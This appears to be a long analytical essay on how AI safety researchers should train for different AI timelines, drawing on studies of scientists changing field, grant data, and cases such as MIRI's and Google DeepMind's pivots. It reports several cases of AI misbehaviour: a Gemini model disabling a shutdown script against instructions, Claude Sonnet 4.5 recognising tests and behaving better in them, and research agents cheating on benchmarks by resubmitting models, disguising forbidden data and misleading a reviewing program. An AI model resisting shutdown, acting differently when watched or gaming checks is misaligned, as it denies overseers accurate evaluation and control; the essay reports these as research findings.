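In the comments on Ord's essay, Greenblatt agreed with much of it but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He gives early arrival a higher probability, considers early futures riskier and easier to target, and expects people to think more clearly about problems that are close to them. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones and do little harm there, whereas work aimed at longer timelines tends to look less transferable to short ones in practice.

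He gives no examples, but the claim is plausible for research results. A method that catches scheming models in 2027 may still work in 2035 if the models are similar, while a theory of some future kind of AI may have nothing to apply to in 2027. But *Timelines to what?* points out that a degree is more flexible than research aimed at a distant date, because the research has to rest on guesses about circumstances that may be quite different. Someone with a degree can decide later what to work on. So if long-term research transfers poorly, that is only weak evidence against long-term training.

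Short-term research may transfer well, as Greenblatt claims, even if the people who do it can't move to other work. A monitor for language models might remain useful for ten years while its designer learns only how to improve it.

His view that short-timeline work does little harm in longer timelines is also open to doubt. Ord told Wiblin that he worries about safety researchers sacrificing their principles to appeal to whichever companies are in the lead. If other companies or governments have taken the lead by the time it matters, the researchers will have made those compromises for nothing.

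The counterargument Greenblatt takes most seriously combines two claims: much of the field's effort should go into making the future good, not only into preventing disaster, and this effort has more leverage if timelines are longer. He currently rejects both claims but is very uncertain. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively accept the second.

### Why people with the same forecast should train differently

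The disagreement between Ord and his critics is fairly small. In the July interview with Wiblin, he agreed that short-timeline work is more concrete, more neglected and aimed at the period when society is least prepared. He rejected only the blanket advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. He would rather people specialise in different time horizons, so that the field as a whole covers the range.

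Delaney also wants people to specialise, even if they all share one forecast. He thinks those who work at leading AI companies or in key government posts should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones.

Suppose Ana runs experiments at an AI company and Ben is 17 and good at mathematics. Both think early and late arrival are equally likely. If they prepare for the right date, Ana would contribute 10 units of useful work under early arrival and 4 under late arrival, while Ben would contribute 1 and 6. For simplicity, preparing for the wrong date is worth nothing. Ana should prepare for early arrival, which gives her an expected 5 units instead of 2, and Ben should prepare for late arrival, which gives him 3 instead of 0.5. Together they can expect 8 units, compared with 5.5 if they both prepare for early arrival.

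The same reasoning suggests that training programmes should differ too. A three-month fellowship for people who can already program and do research is a natural place to prepare for short timelines, so the concentration at MATS is easier to defend than it would be in doctoral funding or student groups. The greater danger is that programmes for younger people will copy the fellowships, leading mathematically gifted undergraduates to spend their degrees preparing for coding tests.

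This division of labour works only if enough people cover the later dates, and people don't agree on whether they do. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord says the people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against early AI and begun to bet on it, though he is unsure because he can't see everything they do. The leverage-weighted figures in *Timelines to what?* put 44% of the weight on the years before 2029 and 13% on those after 2036. tlevin isn't sure the field's present mix is far from this. Delaney suggests finding out how much of the community's effort goes towards each timeline.

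## What does it cost scientists to change field?

A field can safely train nearly everyone for one scenario only if its researchers can move to other work when that scenario doesn't happen. Nobody has measured how hard such moves are in AI safety, but economists and others have studied them in other sciences. Some studies compare scientists' papers on topics close to their earlier work with their papers on more distant topics. Others estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topic.

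### How far a paper is from its authors' earlier work

The largest study, *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), analysed 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020 and 1.8 million US patents from 1980 to 2015. It included only people with at least five papers or five patents.

Pivot size measures how far a researcher has moved from her recent work, based on the journals she cites. The list u records how often her papers from the previous three years cited each journal, and v records the same counts for her new paper. The pivot size is 1 − (u · v)/(|u| |v|), where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of the journals she cited before.

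Suppose a researcher's recent papers cited a machine-learning journal 40 times and a security journal 30 times. Her new paper cites the security journal 30 times and an economics journal 40 times. Only the security journal appears in both lists, so u · v is 30 × 30 = 900. Each vector has length √(40² + 30²) = 50, so her pivot size is 1 − 900/(50 × 50) = 0.64. A paper with several authors gets the average of their pivot sizes. The patent measure uses technology classes instead of journals.

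The main outcome is whether a paper is a "hit", meaning among the 5% most cited in its field and year. The chance of a hit falls steadily as pivot size rises, and other measures show the same pattern.

| Outcome | Papers with the smallest pivots | Papers with the largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Citations compared with the average for the field and year | about 30% above | about 55% below |
| Average citation percentile | 58th | 36th |
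| Share of preprints that a journal or conference publishes within five years | almost all | about two thirds |

The last row uses 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018. It matters because a study of published papers leaves out the moves that went worst. According to the paper's supplement, counting unpublished work lowers the most distant movers' chance of a hit by a further two thirds. The correct figure is one third, because two thirds of their preprints get published.

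Moving from one of 22 broad fields to another raises the average pivot size from about 0.5 to 0.7. Hill and colleagues associate this with a drop of about two percentage points, or roughly 40%, in the chance of a hit. By this measure, scientists who stay in their field already shift surprisingly far from one paper to the next, with an average pivot of about 0.5.

The penalty appears in 93.5% of 153 scientific fields and 91% of 127 patent classes. It has grown over time in 88% of the fields and 76% of the patent classes, so older stories of physicists who moved into biology and transformed it may be a poor guide to what scientists who change field can expect now.

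### Does moving cause the loss?

Scientists who are doing well have little reason to leave their field, so those who move may be the ones whose work was already going badly. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) found some evidence of this, as scientists whose past papers had drawn more citations were less likely to change area in their next paper.

Hill and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing each researcher's distant papers with her own closer ones. Among papers from 2010, going from a pivot size of 0 to 1 lowers the chance of a hit by 7.8 percentage points when all researchers are compared with each other, but by 5.3 points within the same researcher's work. About a third of the apparent penalty therefore comes from differences between researchers. By the smaller figure, a typical change of field would lower the chance of a hit by about one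 percentage point (0.2 × 5.3) instead of two. Even this may be an overestimate, because a researcher could move in the year when her old topic stopped producing good ideas.

To find moves that scientists did not choose, the team studied what happens when a journal retracts a paper that other people have been building on. They followed scientists who had cited any of 13,455 retracted papers before the retraction, excluding the papers' own authors. They compared this group with scientists who had cited different papers from the same journal and year and had published at a similar rate.

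After the retraction, scientists who had cited the paper at least twice moved 0.037 further from their earlier work than the comparison group did, on the scale from 0 to 1. Their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points. For those who had cited it at least once, the figures were 0.025 and 0.4 percentage points.

These losses are small, but they followed small moves. If moving caused all of the loss among scientists who had cited the paper at least twice, a pivot from 0 to 1 would lower the chance of a hit by 19 percentage points, which is implausible because the average paper has only a 5% chance. In a smaller test in psychology, 843 scientists had relied on findings that later failed to replicate. Dividing their loss by the distance they moved gives an even less plausible drop of more than 100 points, though with a very wide margin of error. Most likely, losing a result they relied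 on also harms scientists in other ways, for example by leaving them fewer reliable findings to build on in their next papers.

For lock-in, the total damage matters more than how much each cause contributed. A safety researcher whose threat model collapses is in much the same position as a scientist whose sources have been retracted, and these scientists recovered most of what they had. But a retraction usually removes one source among many, while a new kind of AI could undermine nearly everything a specialist in language models has cited.

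### A test with an urgent topic

In 2020, scientists from almost every field turned to COVID-19, which makes the pandemic the best available test of what happens when a field needs people in a hurry. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 papers from that year with the disease or the virus in the title or abstract. Three of their examples show how far the authors had come:

- One had been studying bat viruses and a related coronavirus in camels, and then worked on isolating the new virus (pivot size 0.18).
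- Another had been working on vaccines for HIV and influenza, and moved to a vaccine for COVID-19 (0.51).
- A third had been modelling patterns of urban crime, and turned to forecasting the spread of the pandemic (0.95).

The papers were too recent for citation counts to mean much, so the team judged them by how often past papers in the same journals had become hits. COVID-19 papers did better than other work on average, but the further scientists had moved from their earlier work, the worse their papers did. The same was true within the work of individual scientists who published on both COVID-19 and other subjects that year.

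Scientists who wrote about COVID-19 had several advantages over those who did not. In most fields, they were more experienced and their earlier work had more impact. Their COVID-19 papers had 1.5 more authors than was usual in their fields, and they worked with new co-authors unusually often. Larger teams and new co-authors were associated with better results, but scientists who moved far from their earlier work still did worse than those who moved a short distance.

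The penalty appeared in 59.5% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5% for other papers from 2020. Some of these fields had only a few dozen COVID-19 papers, so part of the difference may be noise. But it could also mean that outsiders are at less of a disadvantage when a topic is new to everybody. An urgent new threat from AI would probably look similar at first. Anybody who worked on it would get attention, and the people whose earlier work happened to be closest would get the most.

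### What the measure leaves out

In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Kao and Reinstein (2025) summarise a review they organised for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. The reviewer assessed an earlier version of the pivot study and praised its data and the breadth of its findings, but worried about the timing of rewards, changes in what journals like to publish, the use of journals rather than fields to measure distance, and the lack of attention to the benefits of changing field.

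The published version addresses some of this. The penalty is similar after two, five and ten years, whereas it should shrink over time if distant papers only take longer to catch on. Among papers that one person published in one journal, the penalty shrinks by 26%, but it should largely disappear if the cause is journals' bias against newcomers. The penalty also remains when moves are measured between 154 fields instead of some 40,000 journals, although most moves then look smaller.

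None of these checks shows what happens to scientists who change field and stay there. The measure compares each paper with the author's work from the previous three years. Somebody who leaves interpretability for game theory makes a large pivot with her first paper, but by her sixth or seventh she is mostly citing what she cited the year before, so her pivot size is small again. If those later papers do well, the study counts them as successes by someone who stayed close to her earlier work. The penalty thus applies mainly to the first papers after a move, and a scientist with 30 years of work ahead of her can bear a larger penalty than somebody with three.

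Another difficulty is that citations measure how many other researchers found a paper useful or worth mentioning, while a funder who wants to solve a particular problem cares whether it gets solved. The most neglected problems also have the fewest researchers to cite a paper. If moving lowers the chance of a successful paper by 40%, moving is still worthwhile if success on the new topic is worth at least about 1.7 times as much (1 ÷ 0.6). Donors to AI safety often believe that one topic is several times as important as another. And if the old topic has become worthless, as Hanna's monitors for language models did in the earlier example, any chance of success on a useful new topic is better than staying.

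Scientists who move to a distant field also tend to combine sources that few papers have combined before. This gives a field ideas it would not otherwise have had, a benefit that the averages don't show.

Citations probably don't explain the whole result, though. Later patents are also less likely to refer to papers by scientists who moved far from their earlier work. Among 802,000 patents owned by listed companies, the company's share price rose less on the day of the grant if the inventors had moved further from their earlier work. Investors, who have no interest in academic fashion, also seem to think that people do their most valuable work near what they know.

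### Are young scientists better movers?

Most AI safety researchers are early in their careers, so we might expect them to be flexible. Hill and colleagues tested in two ways whether the penalty for changing field depends on experience. They first compared all scientists who published papers in 2010 and found that the penalty grows slowly, becoming about a third larger twenty years after a scientist's first publication than at the start. They then compared each scientist's papers with one another, using only people who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years.

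| Years since first publication | Fall in the chance of a hit for a pivot from 0 to 1 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 5.0 percentage points | 1.1 |
| 4–9 | 3.7 percentage points | 0.9 |
| 10 or more | 3.1 percentage points | 0.8 |

Here the youngest scientists have the largest penalty. The gap between them and the oldest group could be due to chance, and scientists who publish five papers within three years of starting out are unusual. Still, there is no sign in these figures that beginners can change field without a penalty.

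Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, sorted each scientist's papers into topics by linking papers that cite the same work, then measured how often the scientist switched topics. Scientists who switched often in their first 12 years published less over their careers, while those who switched often later published more. At every stage, frequent switchers got fewer citations per paper.

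The later pattern may have little to do with flexibility, since a senior scientist with a large group can work on several topics at once. The early pattern is more relevant here, because few people in AI safety have been publishing for 12 years. But it concerns people who change topic repeatedly, which differs from moving once for a good reason. Young researchers also have more years to make up for what they lose by moving, a clear advantage that neither study measures.

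### What it takes to pay a scientist to move

Citations show how well scientists do after changing field, but not how reluctant they are to change. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates that reluctance using grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also runs competitions for work on a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children, and typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each competition.

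For every competition, Myers knew how much money was on offer, who had applied, and how closely the subject matched each scientist's earlier publications. He measured the match with an algorithm that compares the terms in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. Scientists are more likely to apply when more money is on offer and when the subject is close to their existing work, so one can work out how much extra money makes up for a less closely related subject.

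Suppose 4% of scientists apply to a $2 million competition close to their own work, but only 2% apply to a $2 million competition further from it. If the more distant competition would have to offer $5 million to attract 4%, the extra distance costs $3 million. The real calculation also has to account for rivals, because offering more money attracts more applicants and lowers everyone's chance of winning.

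Myers found that getting scientists to change direction even slightly takes a substantial amount of money. Similarity to their past work matters far more than funding. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a competition's subject has about 100 times as large an effect on whether a scientist applies as being at the 80th percentile.

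In a blog post about his research, Myers estimated that a 30% change in a scientist's work costs roughly $4 million. The figure is useful mainly for its scale. It is more than the NIH awards through any of its common types of grant, yet changes of this size are ordinary. In the study's appendix, Myers illustrates the range of changes with a team that tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Their next project might be a dengue vaccine in monkeys or, more distantly, a new way to track genetic changes in viruses, though both are still virology.

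The price covers everything that makes a scientist reluctant to switch. She may need new equipment, and a single instrument in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000. She would have to learn a subject that others already know, and she may like her present one better. She can usually apply for money to continue her current work. The price would presumably be much lower for somebody whose old topic had lost its funding, which is the situation that matters most for redeployment. NIH staff told Myers that they use these competitions to fill gaps where few scientists are working. If scientists avoid those subjects for good reasons, the price of moving to an ordinary subject may be lower than his estimate.

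The grants did change what people worked on. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the competition. Both effects faded after four to five years. A donor who wants scientists to move permanently may therefore have to keep funding them, or make sure there are jobs for them in the new area.

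Myers also estimated how much research the grants produced and found that targeted competitions seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. A funder who offers money for a neglected topic and lets people decide whether to apply may therefore get good value, even though this doesn't make it any easier for a given scientist to move.

### Would it be cheaper in AI safety?

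It would be a mistake to turn the 40% drop in hits into a transfer fraction of 0.6 and apply it to AI safety. The figure covers papers written around the time of a move, mostly by people who chose to move, and it measures success by citations.

The pivot measure also works poorly for this field. It treats each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so computer scientists can appear to have moved when they have not. This may be why three small computing fields are among the ten fields with no penalty, although the larger computing fields have the usual penalty. The data also exclude researchers with fewer than five publications, including many people who have just finished a fellowship. The studies are more useful for showing what makes moves difficult, and AI safety differs from biomedical science in several of those respects.

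The clearest advantage for AI safety researchers who change field within empirical work is that they can keep most of their tools. An experimenter who moves from monitoring to interpretability keeps her programming language, her software libraries and often the models she was studying, and she has no laboratory to refit. Somebody who goes into theory or biosecurity leaves most of her tools behind, even if some of her other skills carry over. Large experiments also need computing power, which a researcher may lose if she leaves an AI company.

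Short projects also make it easier to change topic. When a project takes ten weeks, as at MATS, a researcher who switches abandons little unfinished work, and a disappointing first attempt at a new topic takes up a few months rather than several years. But some of the work the field might need is inherently slow, and a researcher who moved into it would lose this advantage.

Youth is only a limited reason for optimism, because beginners in other sciences also face the penalty for changing field. Young safety researchers have less expertise to lose and are used to modest salaries, so it should take far less than $4 million to persuade one of them to switch. But NIH's influence fades after a few years, which suggests that scientists drift back to their earlier work. A scientist whose first serious research was a fellowship on language models would drift back to language models.

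A shortage of mentors makes it harder to change field. The scientists who turned to COVID-19 could find new co-authors among thousands of virologists and epidemiologists, but for an AI safety researcher who wants to learn theory, MATS lists only two streams under theory alone. How hard it is to move therefore depends on how many people move at once. One experimenter who switches to theory can probably find a mentor, but if a change in the evidence leads 200 experimenters to look for one in the same year, most will have to teach themselves.

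People in the field also have little time to be bad at something new. A professor with a permanent post can survive two poor years, but a fellow on a six-month extension grant needs results before the money runs out. Publication record was already an obstacle for most fellows in one MATS cohort, and moving to a new area makes the next few papers less likely to do well. Hill and colleagues found that grant-funded research involves mostly small pivots, probably because grants pay for a specific plan. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let a scientist change the focus of her laboratory. Such a grant would be fairly easy to create in AI safety, where a handful of donors provide most of the philanthropic money and a junior researcher's salary is the main expense.

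## What would it cost to redeploy AI safety researchers?

A grant can pay a researcher while she changes fields, but how long she needs depends on how useful her existing skills and connections are in the new work. Programming is useful almost anywhere, while a reference from a well-known mentor in AI safety is valuable mainly within that field.

### What a fellow can take with her

The table lists what someone typically has after an empirical fellowship and a year or two in a safety job, and how much of it would probably keep its value after various moves. Nobody has measured this, so the entries are rough judgements.

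| Asset | Other experiments on language models | Experiments on a new kind of AI | Theory | Policy or biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Nearly all | Most | Little | Some |
| Experimental design | Nearly all | Most | Some | Some |
| Knowledge of how language models behave | Most | Little | Little | Some |
| Published papers | Most | Some | Little | Little |
| References from mentors | Most | Some | Some | Little |
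| Judgement about which problems matter | Most | Some | Some | Little |

Programming skills transfer well, but even a move to a similar job can require a different kind of programming. At the leading AI companies, some people test new safety ideas and others build them into commercial products. According to interviews MATS held in late 2025, the people who build them into products need senior engineering skills that usually take years in industry to acquire, and companies mostly fill these roles with their own engineers. A fellow who has written small experiments for her own use has had little practice navigating a large shared codebase.

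Experimental design may be her most valuable skill. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why the company's interpretability team changed its agenda in late 2025, gives an example. While solving maths problems, the company's model Gemini could prevent its own shutdown by disabling a script, and it sometimes did so even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction mattered more, and changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first. After that, Gemini always complied. The team used no specialised interpretability tools. They looked for an innocent explanation and tested it, a habit that would be just as useful in epidemiology.

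A researcher's knowledge of how language models behave goes out of date even if she stays in the same job. For example, researchers had predicted for years that models would recognise tests and behave differently in them, but they saw almost no sign of this before 2025. It is now a serious obstacle to evaluating models.

A safety researcher's papers and references lose the most value when she leaves the field. The employers MATS interviewed preferred references from safety researchers they knew to ordinary academic ones, because professors commonly claim to have brilliant students. A health agency would probably prefer the academic references, because it has never heard of her mentor. It also would not know how selective her fellowship was. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the acceptance rate of many fellowships below 3%, but that only helps a candidate if the employer knows it.

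Outsiders find a doctorate much easier to interpret. It shows that someone has spent several years on research that examiners accepted, and it usually comes with some peer-reviewed papers. Safety researchers outside universities often skip peer review. According to Transformer, when David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked them why, they tend to answer that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they are too busy. The first reason no longer holds for a researcher who changes field, so she may regret having skipped peer review.

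AI companies probably value a good fellowship project nearly as much as a doctorate, but universities and public health agencies probably value it far less. There seem to be no published data on how former fellows do when they apply for jobs outside AI safety.

A safety researcher's judgement about which problems matter is the hardest thing for an employer to assess. MATS calls this "research taste" and thinks it may be the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Its interviewees said that three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can do independent research or only works well under close supervision. An employer in another field has little chance of judging this when experts in the researcher's own field often can't.

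### If timelines lengthen but language models remain

Longer AGI timelines would be the easiest change for researchers to adapt to, because most of their skills would still apply. Google DeepMind's team would want quick feedback from experiments even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress generally consists of shorter steps.

She might have to learn to run a slow project. The team tries to find out within about two weeks whether a new direction is working, and drops it if there are no promising signs. This teaches people to choose well among quick experiments but gives them little practice at staying with a question that yields nothing for a year. The team accepts that some important discoveries may come from open-ended work, and that part of the field should do it.

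Plenty of academics could teach her to work this way. Transformer reports that AI safety has become a very popular subject in computer science departments, so she could probably find a supervisor for a doctorate. The degree would take about five years and give her a qualification that people outside the field recognise.

### If timelines lengthen and a new kind of AI arrives

If by 2035 the leading systems keep learning after release and do not reason in words, an experimenter would have to learn how developers train them, how they go wrong and which measurements are informative. She could probably run basic experiments within a few months, judging by how quickly ARENA's participants felt they had learned the basics of reinforcement learning. The developers would be the best teachers, but they might not be willing to help. Transformer reports that around 2022 OpenAI and Google DeepMind began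 restricting what their staff could publish, as they turned their research into products.

In response to people who expect a wholly different kind of AI, Google DeepMind's team says it thinks that trying hard to understand the current frontier is a fairly robust strategy because it will adapt as the technology changes. This is plausible for researchers' skills, since they get a lot of practice at learning new systems when a new generation of models arrives every few months. The team is less confident about research results. It concedes that much of what interpretability researchers do doesn't transfer well, and suggests prioritising questions that have stayed relevant for years across different designs, such as superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

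Researchers who study frontier models also have to wait for new designs to appear. Future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of sentences. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but thinks too little is known about them to study the problem productively yet. If a new design develops slowly, experimenters can start when it appears. If a small team could go from unimpressive results to superintelligence with little warning, as Steven Byrnes fears, they would start too late, even if decades passed before it happened.

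Work on theory that applies to many designs can begin earlier, but theory takes much longer to learn. An experimenter with a good mathematics degree might need two or three years to become useful, and one without such a degree might need a doctorate. Either would also have trouble finding a teacher, because few mentors work on theory alone.

### If the main threat changes and time is short

The hardest change to adapt to is a new threat that comes without extra time to retrain. A researcher who learns in 2027 that the greatest danger is a coup or an engineered pandemic, and that it may arrive by 2029, cannot spend three years on a new qualification.

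Some of the new work would still be experiments on language models, which a redeployed researcher could start almost at once. In one exercise that Google DeepMind's team admires, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to discover it. Someone good at this could use much the same methods to look for a model's secret loyalties to a company's chief executive.

The rest of the work would be much less familiar. The employers MATS interviewed said many strong technical candidates don't understand how government works, including which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch and what regulators can do. They thought much of this knowledge comes only from internships and mentors inside government. Successful candidates also build relationships with people who disagree with them, accept partial victories and put up with frustrating procedures.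 These findings are less certain than those about technical work because MATS interviewed fewer people about governance, but they make it doubtful that a three-month course would be enough.

Suppose an experimenter needs six months to learn the basics of policy work and is then half as useful as an experienced official. She will contribute as much as the official would in three months if one year remains, or in 27 months if five years remain. She also leaves her old work undone, and misalignment may still be dangerous when another threat becomes more serious.

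With so little time, it would usually be better to recruit people who already have the scarce skill and teach them about AI. ARENA's experience with scientists from other fields suggests that a virologist could learn the basics of evaluating language models in weeks, whereas an experimenter would need years to become a virologist. The two could work together, with the virologist deciding what counts as a dangerous answer and the experimenter building the test. The field would then need good contacts in other professions more than it would need flexible researchers. A tight-knit community that hires people it already knows would struggle to make those contacts quickly.

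### If AI systems take over the experiments

Automation has already begun to change experimental work. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that how they worked had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build whole software features on their own. Senior engineers get more out of these agents because they notice when the code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept bad code that someone then has to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

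Commenting on its findings, MATS added that AI companies still want Iterators, who are strong experimenters, but admit that AI will largely replace their skills in a few years. The companies want people who also have some of a Connector's ability to create new research agendas, or at least Iterators with exceptional taste. Ryan Kidd of MATS had suggested in 2025 that mentors might start to value knowledge of AI safety strategy again for the same reason. He also thought that demand for Connectors could surge once AI agents make theoretical ideas easier to test. Oliver Habryka, his main critic in that discussion, doubted that the categories captured anything important.

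Those are predictions, but there is now some direct evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on a task that many safety fellows would recognise. Chen did this work as an Anthropic fellow, so a safety fellowship helped automate part of the work safety fellows do.

The agents tried to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistakes) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, write it up and train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks and disqualified any method that made it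 clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a further benchmark hidden from the agents.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

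Each agent also cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost $128, not counting the graphics processors or the initial literature review, while eight hours of one person's time costs $1,200.

But the comparison was unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from each result and try again, while the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. An Iterator's main strength is learning quickly from one experiment what to try next, and the researchers had no chance to do that.

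A second test is more worrying for people who hope to move from running experiments to directing them. The team started 30 runs with an idea from a human researcher and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so on these tasks, at least, an experienced person's suggestion about where to begin had no measurable benefit.

However, all the agents began by reading existing human research and mostly followed it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations of one established approach. The agents could also improve only what a benchmark measured. People had chosen the ten faults and the tests for them, and Chen and colleagues point out that the agents would have nothing to work on if a danger were new or too rare to have a test. Some faults may appear only when a model works for days, and each experiment would then take far longer than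 30 minutes.

Someone also has to check whether the agents cheat. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Others disguised forbidden training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might escape it.

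Anthropic makes the model that did so well in this study, and nobody independent seems to have repeated the study. Still, Anthropic had reported a similar result on its *Alignment Science Blog* earlier in 2026, when its agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The evidence is good enough to expect that fine-tuning a model to do better on an existing benchmark will soon be a poor basis for a career.

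An experimenter would therefore need to get better at deciding what to measure, designing tests for dangers that nobody has seen yet, and noticing when an impressive result is wrong. She already has some skill in each, but no known course teaches them quickly. Google DeepMind's team advises researchers whose open-ended projects keep failing to do more focused work for a while, because the skills they learn will help them explore better later. If agents take over the focused work, beginners may lose the practice that would have taught them good judgement. Senior researchers could teach them directly, but their time is the field's scarcest resource.

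Automation would make some other career moves easier. A mathematician could test her theory without first learning to train models, and a virologist could have an agent build the evaluation she designed. It might then be easier to bring experts from other fields into safety research than to train experimenters in those fields.

### How MIRI and Google DeepMind changed direction

Two organisations have already moved their researchers or their money away from an established line of work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the bigger move, from technical research to policy and communication.

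MIRI had changed course several times before (MIRI, 2024). Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and turned to alignment around 2003 after deciding that greater intelligence would not make AI more moral. The institute later built a community of people concerned about existential risk, took up theoretical research in 2013, and began a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020 it announced that this programme had largely failed. It spent the next two years looking for something better and chose its new direction in 2023.

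MIRI (2024) reported in its end-of-year update that it had spent the year hiring and training new staff, and that a book and several papers were on the way. When a reader complained that the update hardly mentioned any achievements, a staff member replied that much of the year's energy had gone into "revving up". MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, so even an organisation that had already chosen its direction needed at least a year and several million dollars to build the teams to pursue it.

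MIRI acquired its new skills mainly by hiring people who had them. In June 2024 it parted with its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the theory of how goal-directed systems reason. According to MIRI, its leaders considered changing the team's focus, or handling its money while it worked independently, before deciding to separate completely. Two senior figures, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time, so in this case theorists clearly lost their jobs because of short timelines.

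In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, one of those researchers says that discussions about the team's future took up much of their research time in the first half of 2024, and that grant applications and job-hunting took up more of it afterwards. After more than a month without a job, the researcher still had no funding and set up a page for small donations. All this time went into staying in the same field, before any retraining.

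The team did gain some freedom. A supporter who was helping its members find a new home at first thought MIRI was making a serious mistake, but came to believe they would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than working for an organisation that had lost hope in their research. At that point the members had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a much smaller change. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team gave up trying to understand models completely and turned to safety problems where it could measure progress. The team reports that its skills, tools and research taste transferred well.

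The team's example is a problem Anthropic ran into when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model seemed to have stopped misbehaving altogether, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered its internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers needed experience with a model's internals, but not a complete understanding of them.

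More specialised expertise turned out to be less useful. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools for separating a model's internal activity into concepts people can understand. It now thinks it made significant errors in how it did this work. Six months after the publication that inspired the work, it had learned little about whether the approach would succeed. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, a correction Anthropic derived from a single pair of prompts worked better than anything the autoencoders provided.

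The team gave this account itself, soon after the change, while it was recruiting others to its new approach. Nobody has compared the quality of its research before and after. One commenter thought that judging projects by their likely effect within ten years would steer people away from important discoveries, and the team admits that its own members disagree about how much open-ended work to do. Still, the contrast with MIRI is what one would expect from the pivot penalty. Interpretability researchers could move to nearby problems and keep most of what they knew, while MIRI had to find new people for work far from its old research.

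### The price of retraining 500 people

For its autumn 2026 fellowship, MATS offers a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. At those rates, retraining 500 safety researchers for three months would cost 500 × 3 × $13,000 = $19.5 million, before housing, meals, travel and staff. Those 500 would be about a fifth to a quarter of the number that fellowships were expecting to train in 2026. The field's largest donors could afford this. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million towards work on transformative AI in about two years.

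The cost would depend on what the 500 people were learning. Computing makes up $12 million of it, but people studying mathematics or preparing to work in government need very little computing. Three months of stipends alone would cost $7.5 million. However, three months is far too short for theory, and two years of stipends would cost $60 million.

An experienced researcher may also not accept $5,000 a month. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, three months of full-time work (520 hours) is worth $78,000 per person, or $39 million for all 500. This figure is a better estimate of the real cost because it roughly reflects the value of the research they would miss while learning.

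A shortage of mentors could limit redeployment before a shortage of money does. If each mentor takes 1.2 fellows on average, few enough for close supervision, training 500 people at once would require about 417 mentors. Splitting them into four rounds would reduce this to about 104, if the same mentors took part in each. At MATS's current pace of three fellowships a year, the last round would finish about 15 months after the first began. That delay is acceptable if timelines have lengthened, but not if a new threat is two years away.

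The ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor is an assumption, and larger groups would require fewer mentors. Applicants to mentor at MATS in winter 2024–25 wanted about 2.6 fellows each. At that ratio, the programme would need 192 mentors at once or 48 over four rounds. But the heads of technical organisations told MATS that a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of the work declines, and people changing field probably need more attention than most.

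Paying 417 mentors $150 an hour for five hours a week over 13 weeks would be fairly cheap, at about $4 million. That might be enough to attract good mentors for a move into biosecurity or policy, since thousands of virologists and former officials could teach those subjects. The theory of AI alignment has few teachers, so higher pay would mostly move them from one programme to another.

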